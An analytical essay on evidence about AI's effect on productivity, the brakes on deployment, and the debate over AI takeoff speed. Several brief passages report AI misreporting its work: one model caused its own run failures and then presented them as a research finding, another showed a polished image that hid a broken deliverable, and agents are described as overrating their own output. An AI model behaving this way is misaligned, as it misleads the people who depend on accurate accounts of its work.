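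In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured the effect of chatbots on pay and hours using official Danish records rather than managers' impressions. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as marketing, IT support and teaching, and linked the answers to monthly records through December 2024. They then compared changes in pay and hours for people and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for those that didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either pay or hours.

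This is strong evidence that chatbots hadn't yet disrupted these jobs, but it doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. If a worker uses the time saved to do extra tasks, the employer gains while pay and hours don't change. In the 2025 version of the study, workers reported saving 3% of their time on average, about an hour a week, and little of the benefit reached their wages.

### Trials of particular tasks

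Researchers find much larger gains when they study one task at a time. In an experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a large field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Novices gained far more, and the most experienced workers gained little.

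In early 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, because they spent so much time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the output. They still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save.

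That result is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more. Many programmers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. The same problem will make it hard to run trials of the even stronger agents of late 2026.

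### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose AI makes certain tasks 20% cheaper, and those tasks make up 5% of an economy that produces $100 of output. It frees $1 worth of labor and equipment, which can produce something else, so output rises by about 1%. The economist Daron Acemoglu turned this idea into a forecast of TFP with four inputs:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × saving on labor costs × labor's share of the tasks' cost

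The last input is needed because, in this calculation, AI reduces only the labor costs of a task. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula, also in 2024, and got a gain about ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs of both papers. The table's last column starts with Acemoglu's forecast and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, one at a time.

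| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after replacing this input too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

The first two inputs, the share of tasks AI can do and the share of those that firms will find worth handing over, together make the gain 6.5 times as large. The saving per task, which trials measure, adds a factor of only 1.5. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the two shares, and more trials of writing or coding can't settle it. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, a field where installing a system can cost more than the labor it saves. Both papers are also older than the agents that now do long programming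 jobs, so both shares have probably risen.

Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 and gave three scenarios for the six years to 2030, with total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. In the highest, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases, and it more than doubles productivity where they use it. That is about 2.1% a year, far below the 19% that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. But the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and, more importantly for the dispute about takeoff, AI that speeds up research.

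The same method gives a rough estimate of the gain so far. If the 41% of American workers who used generative AI at work in late 2025 each saved 3% of their time, as the Danish workers reported, the total saving would be about 1.2% of all working time. With a labor share of 60%, that would raise output by about 0.7%, provided people used the saved time to produce something. This is a little above Furman's half a point. It is probably too high, because the Danish workers were in jobs where chatbots are unusually useful.

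These are gains in the level of productivity, so their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level, but note that economies have been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's formula with an adoption timeline modeled on earlier technologies such as computers. On such a timeline, each of the first few years contributes much less than a tenth of the ten-year gain.

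### Too little use so far

The simplest explanation for the small national effect is that people don't use AI much. Executives in the four-country survey used it for 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. A 25% improvement would raise it by less than 1%, and few managers would notice gains this small among the other things that change sales from year to year.

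If light use of AI is the reason, the heaviest users should already show clear gains. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and become much more productive, while most have not yet deployed it widely. The information sector's recent growth fits this view, but comparisons across all industries give it little support. The explanation would also fail if AI use kept growing rapidly for several more years without raising productivity.

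### Hidden investment and the J-curve

According to Furman, a third group of firms have become less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have nothing to sell from that work yet. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a line that dips before it rises.

For example, a firm of 100 people sells $20 million of goods a year. It moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $19 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%. If those five people had built a $1 million warehouse instead, accountants would have counted the warehouse as investment, and measured productivity would have stayed the same. Two years later the five return to their old jobs, and the new way of working raises sales to $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm produces only 10% more than at the start.

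Syverson, who developed the idea with Brynjolfsson and Rock, says the dip for other technologies could last well over a decade and hide more than 10% of productivity in total. For AI itself, Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, cites a Census Bureau working paper that found a J-curve among early industrial users. The working paper covers industrial AI rather than chatbots, and Messer founded a company that sells AI.

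Growth figures alone can't disprove the J-curve, because it is consistent with both slow growth during the dip and fast growth during the rise. But we can estimate how much unmeasured investment it would require. To hide one point of growth a year for three years, unmeasured spending on reorganization would have to rise by 3% of GDP. That is about $970 billion a year, more than the four largest data center builders will spend in 2026. Unmeasured investment could plausibly account for a few tenths of a point of hidden growth a year, but it is unlikely to account for a hidden boom.

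The usual historical example is the slow electrification of factories. Factories changed fundamentally only in the 1920s, when each machine got its own motor, according to a timeline from the San Francisco Fed (2026). A reader objected to Syverson that this pattern was a threshold rather than a smooth curve, since a factory gained little until its owner rebuilt it around the new motors. If firms have to rebuild around AI in the same way, each firm's gains could come suddenly, but the national total could still rise smoothly because firms wouldn't all rebuild in the same year.

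### Mismeasurement

Productivity figures could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to reorganization. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that output per hour combines estimates of spending, prices and hours, all of which contain errors and are later revised. He also calculates that productivity growth in the year to mid-2026 was only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend.

Some of AI's benefits go uncounted, such as free chatbot advice that replaces paid advice. The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, had to estimate its effects indirectly from industry data. Their main model links AI with higher productivity, though they qualify the result with an alternative model.

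Other errors make productivity look too high. Employers can safely include unauthorized immigrants when they report employment to the BLS, but leave them out of the state unemployment insurance reports that the BLS later uses to correct its totals. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* warns that this omission could bias the estimates. If the statistics missed 1% of hours worked, productivity would look about 1% higher than it is.

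Mismeasurement can explain why AI's effect looks small only if the errors are growing, since an error of constant size doesn't affect growth, and only if they are largest where people use AI most. Free chatbots meet the first condition because their use has grown so quickly. But to hide a percentage point of annual growth, the uncounted benefits would have to increase by over $300 billion every year, and nobody has shown that they do.

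### Work that still needs people

Frey argues that AI will raise productivity less than computers did, because somebody has to check its work. He calls the time spent on checking a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot can make things up, including court cases. In April 2026 the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing with fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers found before the firm's own reviewers did.

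Suppose a report takes ten hours, six for drafting and four for meetings and research. AI cuts drafting to one hour, but the draft needs three hours of checking. The report now takes eight hours, so output per hour rises by 25%. If checking takes five hours, the report still takes ten, so output per hour doesn't rise even though drafting is six times as fast.

If this explanation is right, gains should be larger where people can check the work easily. That fits the results in customer support, where the problems are fairly standard, and in METR's first trial, where experts had to review code against mostly unwritten standards. It also fits the concentration of AI spending in engineering, since programmers can run automatic tests on much of what an agent writes. But checking can get easier. METR's second trial suggests that better models need less correction, and AI can increasingly test its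 own code.

Tasks that AI can't do at all set a firmer limit. If AI did a fifth of all work instantly and for free, and everything else took as long as before, output per hour would rise by 25% at most. If AI did half, it could double. This is another form of Yudkowsky's point about bottlenecks. Gains can be very large only once AI can do most of the work.

### When would national statistics show it?

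An effect can be real and still be too small for national statistics to detect. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, annualized growth in output per hour in the San Francisco Fed's figures ranged from 0.1% to 4.6%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about two points. If that is the usual amount of noise, and it is independent from quarter to quarter, a change in growth becomes clear when it is about twice as large as the noise in the average:

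smallest visible change ≈ 2 × 2 points ÷ √(number of quarters)

That comes to two points after one year and one point after four years. The table applies the formula to the forecasts above.

| Forecast | AI's addition to growth | Time until it would be clear |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | About 800 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 0.5 points a year | About 15 years |
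| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | Almost nine years |
| Korinek and colleagues, highest scenario | 2.1 points a year | About one year |

Furman's half a point since 2019 is less than 0.1 points a year, so national statistics can neither confirm nor refute it.

Even these times are too short, because they assume that we know the old trend exactly and know when the change began. The boom of the late 1990s raised growth by almost two percentage points, which by this formula should have been clear in little more than a year. But in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth* (2026), a statistical model given only the data up to 1997 still left it uncertain whether a boom had begun. With data to the end of 2025, the same model gives a 57% chance that the United States is in a new period of high growth when it uses labor productivity, and a 21% chance when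 it uses TFP.

Labor productivity has grown faster than TFP, as it did in the 1990s, which is some reason for optimism. But a year of 10% growth, which Christiano thought very likely before takeoff, would be so far above the usual rate that it would stand out within a quarter or two.

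## Is regulation or unreliability the main brake on deployment?

AI has had so little effect on productivity in large part because people use it lightly. Yudkowsky blamed regulation for the light use. Another possibility is that AI still makes too many mistakes to be worth using for most jobs.

If regulation is the main brake on deployment, AI should already have transformed work that needs no license or permit, such as marketing and graphic design, but be used less in medicine, law, transport and construction, even for tasks it does equally well. If unreliability is the main brake, use should rise in every industry as error rates fall, and should lag wherever AI still makes mistakes, even in work that needs no license or permit.

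To isolate the effect of regulation, we have to compare more and less regulated jobs that AI does equally well. If a hospital rejects a tool because it misreads scans, that isn't evidence that regulation slowed deployment. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few. That makes it less likely that AI has improved much faster at one industry's paperwork than at another's, although the study leaves out physical work such as surgery and bricklaying.

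### Dourado's closed sectors

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), Dourado looked at large sectors of the economy and asked what AI could change in each. In housing, he thought the main obstacle was land-use policy, which depends on local politics. In energy, new solar farms, power lines and mines face years of permits, opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the US government had opposed reducing freight-train crews by even one person. In medicine, he cited a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Computers and the internet hadn't removed these obstacles, and he saw no reason why AI would.

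Media was the only industry he was sure AI would disrupt, because publishing a newsletter doesn't require an environmental review. But he put media at perhaps 2% of world output, and he doubted that even a million times more content would change his life.

Dourado's four sectors make up very roughly 40% of the US economy. If they never grew again and everything else doubled in four years, total output would rise by 60%, or about 12% a year. For total output to double in four years, everything else would have to grow by 28% a year instead of 19%. Stagnation in these sectors would therefore make Christiano's four-year doubling harder without ruling it out. But the calculation is generous to Christiano because it assumes people would keep valuing the extra output as much as they do now.

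A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* replied that semiconductors alone could speed up growth even if all four sectors stagnated. The commenter estimated that the industry would become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, and around 2030 if it doubled every year. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the latest year, but one company's sales don't measure the whole industry's output.

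Dourado, posting as elidourado, later added that the obstacles might become more obvious once AI was making unregulated industries very productive. That hasn't happened yet outside software. Most unregulated work still uses little AI, so his argument may be right about the future without explaining the present.

### Cars, hospitals and export controls

Driverless taxis allow a comparison between a permissive state, Arizona, and a strict one, California. Since 2018 Arizona has let companies run cars without a driver on little more than a promise to obey traffic law, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. California required permits from two agencies and didn't let Waymo charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Regulation therefore delayed this service in San Francisco by at most three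 years, and probably less, because the city's streets are harder to drive on.

Waymo had permission to operate in Phoenix, but it expanded there one area at a time, and years later people still drove nearly all the cars in the city. The company had to make its cars reliable in each new place, and each car was expensive.

Regulators also react to failures. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the next year. The suspension could be counted as a regulatory obstacle, but a more reliable car wouldn't have lost its permit.

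In medicine, approval has often come well before widespread use. A Swedish randomized trial of about 80,000 women reported in 2023 that radiologists with AI support found at least as many breast cancers with 44% less reading work. By then US regulators had authorized more than 500 medical AI devices. But in American insurance claims up to mid-2023, Wu and colleagues found only two types of AI device that doctors had billed for more than 10,000 times. Claims understate use, because hospitals also use some AI without billing for it separately. The obstacles that remained after approval included insurers that didn't pay for the devices, and payment rules can slow adoption as much as safety rules.

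The US government has also stopped AI deployment in software, where companies had rarely needed permission. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. The models returned on July 1. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* covered the end of the restrictions on one of them, Fable 5, and OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

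This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that governments will step in once AI becomes powerful enough to worry them. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, all but one of them in a quarter when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%. It can't explain why most firms used so little AI before June or after July, and firms could still buy cheaper models while it lasted.

Voters may prove harder to satisfy than the Commerce Department. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. These votes restrict where companies can build data centers, not how people can use AI, and a company that loses in one town can try another, as Christiano told Yudkowsky about factories. The votes could matter a lot if they spread to states or countries, but they came too late to have held back AI use in 2026.

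### Work without a regulator

Freelance work is a good place to look for unreliability, because hardly any of it needs a license. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that people had completed for pay or to a professional standard, including animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave AI agents the client's brief and files for each project to complete, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

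The best AI agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Almost half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about a sixth included corrupt or unusable files. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Removing all regulation that month would not have enabled AI to do the other 97.5% of projects.

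The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest. The last column shows what each score would mean for a hypothetical 100-step job that an error in any step would ruin.

| Best agent | Date | Projects completed | Error rate per step that would give this score |
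|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 1.8% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.9% |

Better models and a more generous test setup both contributed to the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it passed review or the budget ran out. The export controls interrupted the testing after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

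A system that fails 59% of the time still can't replace a freelancer, and the index leaves out work that requires talking with a client or a team. But if unreliability is what holds back deployment, use should grow quickly after an improvement this large. Use did grow quickly during the year, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose about fivefold, although much of that came from coding, which is a small part of the index.

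Many of the early successes in the index were in audio and image work, so Dourado was right that AI would do well in media first. But in July the center judged that a client wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's animated advertisement, and regulation played no part in that failure.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and steps fail independently, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore finishes only about 37% of 100-step jobs, and the longest job it can finish at least half the time has about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, that limit rises to about 690 steps, so making a tenth as many errors lets an agent do jobs about ten times as long.

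The same arithmetic shows why use can change little for a while despite rapid progress. On the 100-step job in the table, the agent's error rate fell by three-quarters in about a year, but it still failed more often than it succeeded. To finish 90% of such jobs, it would need an error rate of about 0.1%, a further eightfold reduction.

Catching errors helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five, it completes 82% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. This is why adding a critic helped the Remote Labor Index agents, since agents tend to overrate their own work.

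However, the formula doesn't describe freelance work well. It predicts that agents fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

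Many failures may happen because one step of a job needs a skill AI lacks. If an agent gets 20 steps right 99.9% of the time each and one step right 40% of the time, it will finish about 39% of jobs. Shortening the jobs would barely help, because nearly all the failures come from the one bad step. If this pattern is common, a single improvement can suddenly make AI useful for a whole group of jobs, and measuring average accuracy wouldn't predict it.

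Models also fell short when tested on an organization's own tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models in November, and none met that standard.

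Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. This is only one example, but it fits the unreliability explanation, because Epoch began handing over the work once AI could do it properly. Epoch's staff study AI, and many other organizations would probably take longer to notice that AI had become good enough.

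Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that simple mistakes and made-up facts are no longer the newest models' main weaknesses, and that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe. He adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Managers may find subtle weaknesses harder to plan around than obvious ones, so use of the models could lag behind their measured accuracy.

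### Cost and checking

An unreliable tool can still be worth trying if it is cheap enough. A client who tries AI before hiring a freelancer saves money on average when

chance that AI succeeds × freelancer's price > cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking it

The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of AI use per project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. Even if checking were free, an attempt at a $200 project would need a 75% chance of success to pay for itself if it cost $150, and a 25% chance if it cost $50. Under the same assumption, a $150 attempt is worthwhile for projects that cost more than $363 at a 41.3% success rate, and more than $188 at 80%. Greater reliability therefore makes AI worth using for cheaper projects even if its price stays the same.

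These are spending limits, and many attempts would cost less. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper than the version before it, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, still judged it too expensive for many tasks. Cost is probably not the main obstacle for the median firm, which could double its AI spending for another $16 per employee a month. It matters more for firms considering agents that work for hours.

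Checking an AI's work can cost more than running the AI. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with AI, the automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. For now, anyone who buys this kind of work needs a person who can open the files and recognize a bad result.

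### Reorganizing work

In a 2023 debate, Clancy described a model of invention that shows why a capable tool isn't enough (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Suppose an invention requires many tasks, and machines become able to do half of them instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks leave, the other half take as long as before, so inventions come no faster. If they retrain and join the people doing the remaining tasks, each invention takes half the time. All of the gain depends on moving people to new work, which can take a firm years.

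Besiroglu replied that earlier machines took over small parts of production and needed many expensive changes around them. AI that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once and need fewer changes. If he is right, reorganization slows deployment a great deal now but would slow it much less as AI approaches AGI.

Anthropic faces few of the usual obstacles to deploying AI, because its staff trust the technology, its managers want to use it, and it makes its own models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted new tools. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

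But people couldn't keep up with what the agents produced. Reading it all would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. Staff started building tools to monitor their agents, and hiring managers began to put more weight on judgment and less on technical knowledge. The problem is mostly organizational, but unreliability is part of the cause, because people wouldn't need to read so much if they could trust the agents' work.

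Access to company data is a related problem, since an agent may need information kept in old databases, emails or employees' heads. Missing information probably explains some disappointing results in ordinary offices, but it can't explain those on the Remote Labor Index, because the researchers made sure that each brief and its files contained everything the job required.

### Is there enough computing?

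A shortage of computing power would also slow deployment by limiting how much AI companies can sell. Anthropic says it can't meet demand, and Carollo and colleagues expect prices for some data center components to keep rising for a time because demand exceeds production capacity.

But the price of AI has been falling, and a shortage that held back most firms should make it rise. Anthropic, for example, cut its price when it released Fable 5.2. A shortage most affects firms that run agents all day, and they already use far more AI than other firms. A firm that spends $16 per employee a month is not limited by a shortage of data centers.

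Outside rich countries, more basic shortages can hold back deployment. The World Bank found that 23.4% of formal Indian firms used AI, compared with 42.7% of American firms, according to Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*. The gap was larger for advanced uses, and the bank warned that missing skills, unreliable electricity and poor broadband could slow the spread of AI. Relaxing AI regulation would not fix these problems.

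### What firms say

When the US Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2023–24 why they had no plans to use AI, by far the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their business. In Eurostat surveys, EU firms that considered AI and decided against it have cited a lack of expertise more often than legal uncertainty. These answers suggest few firms see regulation as the main obstacle.

These surveys are weak evidence that unreliability is the main brake, however. A roofing company that says AI doesn't apply to it may have tried a chatbot and found it useless, or may never have thought about it. The American answers also predate AI agents. And a firm rarely names a rule against something it has never tried, so the surveys could easily miss the obstacles that worried Dourado.

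### A programmer and a lawyer

Software and law both consist largely of text, and AI is good at both. In September 2026 the best agent scored 75.5% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* for long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Suppose a programmer and a lawyer each earn $100 an hour and have a ten-hour task. AI can draft either task almost for free, but a quarter of its drafts are wrong. The programmer can check a draft in an hour by running tests, while the lawyer needs four hours to read the cited cases. Both catch nine out of ten bad drafts and redo those themselves. An undetected error costs the programmer's firm $2,000 to fix and the lawyer $20,000 in penalties and damages.

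| Average per task | Programmer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Redoing bad drafts | 2.25 hours | 2.25 hours |
| Labor saved | $675 | $375 |
| Cost of errors that slip through | $50 | $500 |
| **Gain from using AI** | **$625** | **−$125** |
| Gain if only 5% of drafts are wrong | $845 | $455 |
| Gain if the lawyer pays nothing for errors | $625 | $375 |

The programmer uses AI and the lawyer doesn't, although the drafts are equally good. The lawyer would use AI if the liability were removed, but also if the error rate fell to 5%. Liability costs the lawyer $500 per task when a quarter of drafts are wrong and $100 when 5% are, so the same rule discourages use much more when the tool is unreliable. Someone who noticed only that lawyers have a regulator and programmers don't would blame regulation and overlook the error rate.

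Better AI helps the client more than removing liability does, because it prevents most of the errors, while removing liability leaves them in place and makes the client pay for them. A rule that makes people pay for their mistakes can therefore slow deployment without making the economy poorer. Other rules do more harm. If a state let only licensed lawyers sell legal drafts, a company with a perfect AI still couldn't sell them directly to the public.

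Licensing also can't explain why engineering teams do most of the AI spending in Ramp's data, since sales, marketing and customer service departments rarely need permission to use AI either. More likely, engineering teams spend the most because programmers can test their results quickly, as in the example, and because AI companies have worked hardest on coding.

For work done on computers, unreliability and the effort of checking AI's output have probably held back deployment more than regulation has. Regulation could still keep AI from changing housing, energy, transport and medicine, but it has mostly not blocked anything there yet, because few AI systems could do those jobs unaided even if the law allowed it. That will change if reliability keeps improving at its 2026 pace. If marketing departments and design studios then start to use AI as heavily as programmers do, while hospitals and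 builders with equally good tools don't increase their use, the case that regulation is the main brake will become much stronger.

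## How far should AI's revenue shift belief between the two views?

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion is compatible with a fast takeoff, but a gradualist would have predicted it more confidently. In 2023 Christiano worked out how far this difference should shift belief between the two views, in an online exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff.

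### Christiano's odds

Christiano asked how much general AI will earn in a year before explosive growth begins. Gradualists expect tens of trillions of dollars, so they are sure revenue will pass every smaller amount first. People who expect a fast takeoff think revenue will peak lower, but they rarely name a figure. Christiano guessed a range for them, from $10 million (the scale of ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion (a little below his own prediction). He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes a peak between $10 million and $100 million as likely as one between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

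That range covers six factors of ten. When revenue reaches $1 billion and no takeoff has happened, it has passed through two of them. Someone who expected a fast takeoff gave this a four in six chance, while a gradualist was certain of it, so the evidence favors a slow takeoff by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, the chance was only two in six, and the odds are 3 to 1. For any even spread of this kind:

odds for a slow takeoff = log(top of range ÷ bottom of range) ÷ log(top of range ÷ revenue so far)

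At $130 billion in revenue, this gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2 to 1 in favor of a gradual takeoff. Someone who thought gradual and fast takeoffs equally likely would now give a fast one a 24% chance. Someone who started at 90% for a fast takeoff would drop to 74%, and someone who started at 99% would drop to 97%.

Accounting disputes hardly affect the odds, because the scale is logarithmic. If the true revenue were 30% lower, the odds would fall from 3.2 to 2.9. Changing the range would affect them much more.

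| Range for peak revenue before a fast takeoff | Odds for a slow takeoff at $130 billion | Odds at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5.6 to 1 | Fast takeoff all but ruled out |
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's) | 3.2 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
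| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | Even | Even |

Yudkowsky never gave a range, but the exceptions he made for coding and AI companions suggest that he would have found $130 billion in revenue less surprising than Christiano's spread implies. Suppose he had given revenue a 70% chance of reaching $130 billion and a 10% chance of reaching $1 trillion, since he thought his view more or less prohibited trillions. The odds would be only 1.4 to 1 today but 10 to 1 at $1 trillion, so the next eightfold increase in revenue would be much stronger evidence than all the growth so far.

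Another participant asked why Christiano emphasized odds this small, since they would barely change a confident person's view. Christiano answered that people usually get at most about a factor of two in a messy debate between realistic views. Ten such factors would take someone from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so a person who ignores each one as too small to matter will never change their mind.

### Byrnes's objections

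Byrnes didn't think large language models were early versions of AGI. He expected AGI to come from a kind of AI nobody had built yet, so he didn't think his belief in a fast takeoff implied anything about what chatbots would earn. He compared it to conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. A physicist might estimate the half-life from other parts of physics, and a surprising result wouldn't cast doubt on conservation of energy. Byrnes said he would forecast chatbot revenue from what the systems can do and how big their markets are. Christiano came up with the even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion, and Byrnes objected to having it attributed to him.

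Christiano replied that anyone who makes a claim about takeoff speed also makes a claim about weaker AI. If weaker systems transform the world before AGI, the takeoff was slow, whatever AGI does afterward. This answers the tritium comparison well. Conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life, but anyone who expects a fast takeoff has to expect AI's revenue before AGI to stay below the level it would reach if weaker AI transformed the world.

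Byrnes then suggested that weaker AI might become about as important as the internet or the car and level off there, without changing how anyone should think about AGI. Christiano agreed that this was possible, but asked how likely Byrnes thought each level was, and whether $10 billion a year, or $100 billion, would be no evidence at all. Someone could consistently say that neither would be evidence by putting all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, as in the last row of the table. Christiano asked what principle could make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

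The participant who had questioned the size of the odds gave a partial answer, saying that some people divide thinking into weak and strong kinds and expect only the strong kind to grow into general intelligence. They judge a new system by whether it does anything they thought weak thinking couldn't do, and revenue is little evidence of that. Christiano said he had only seen vague accounts of this division and asked for a list of tasks that language models would never manage. That seems a fair request, because without a list no result could count against the division.

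Yudkowsky's argument about regulation does suggest a way to judge AI's revenue by its size. Byrnes put the information technology industry at over $1 trillion a year. If regulators confined AI to that industry and a few others like it, AI could plausibly earn $1 trillion but would have great difficulty earning $10 trillion. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes people who predicted only that governments would keep AI from changing things like housing and medicine, and who therefore give gradualists no credit for ChatGPT. Revenue from coding doesn't test that prediction. But this reasoning assumes that regulation strictly limits AI, and so far unreliability seems to have held AI back more.

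Byrnes's best objection was that a billion-dollar AI industry was always foreseeable. He put the translation industry at about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so he argued that nobody sensible would have expected weaker AI to peak below $1 billion. But Christiano didn't think it was obvious in advance that training a system to imitate people would produce something able to handle customer support, write marketing copy and help programmers. Byrnes accepted that anyone surprised by those abilities should change their mind, but thought the revenue then gave them little reason to change it further.

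If Byrnes is right about the first billion, the range should start at $1 billion. Revenue in 2023 would then have been no evidence, and today's revenue would favor a slow takeoff by 2.1 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1. He also called $1 billion a drop in the bucket next to the information technology industry, which was true in 2023, but it would be hard to say the same of $130 billion.

Two years later, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes still expected language models to fall short of AGI. As a test, he asked whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. AI companies could earn a trillion dollars by selling tools to people without any of their systems passing this test, so AI's ability to work on its own is better evidence about his view than its revenue. In 2023 he mostly expected language models to level off at assisting smart people rather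 than replacing them. AI has since proved famous theorems, which is stronger evidence against that expectation than any sales figure.

### Time instead of money

The calculation can also be based on time. Yudkowsky thought AGI might arrive at any point, and its absence so far makes his view a little less likely. On this reading, revenue grows until AGI interrupts it, so the update depends on how many years have passed rather than how many factors of ten revenue has grown by.

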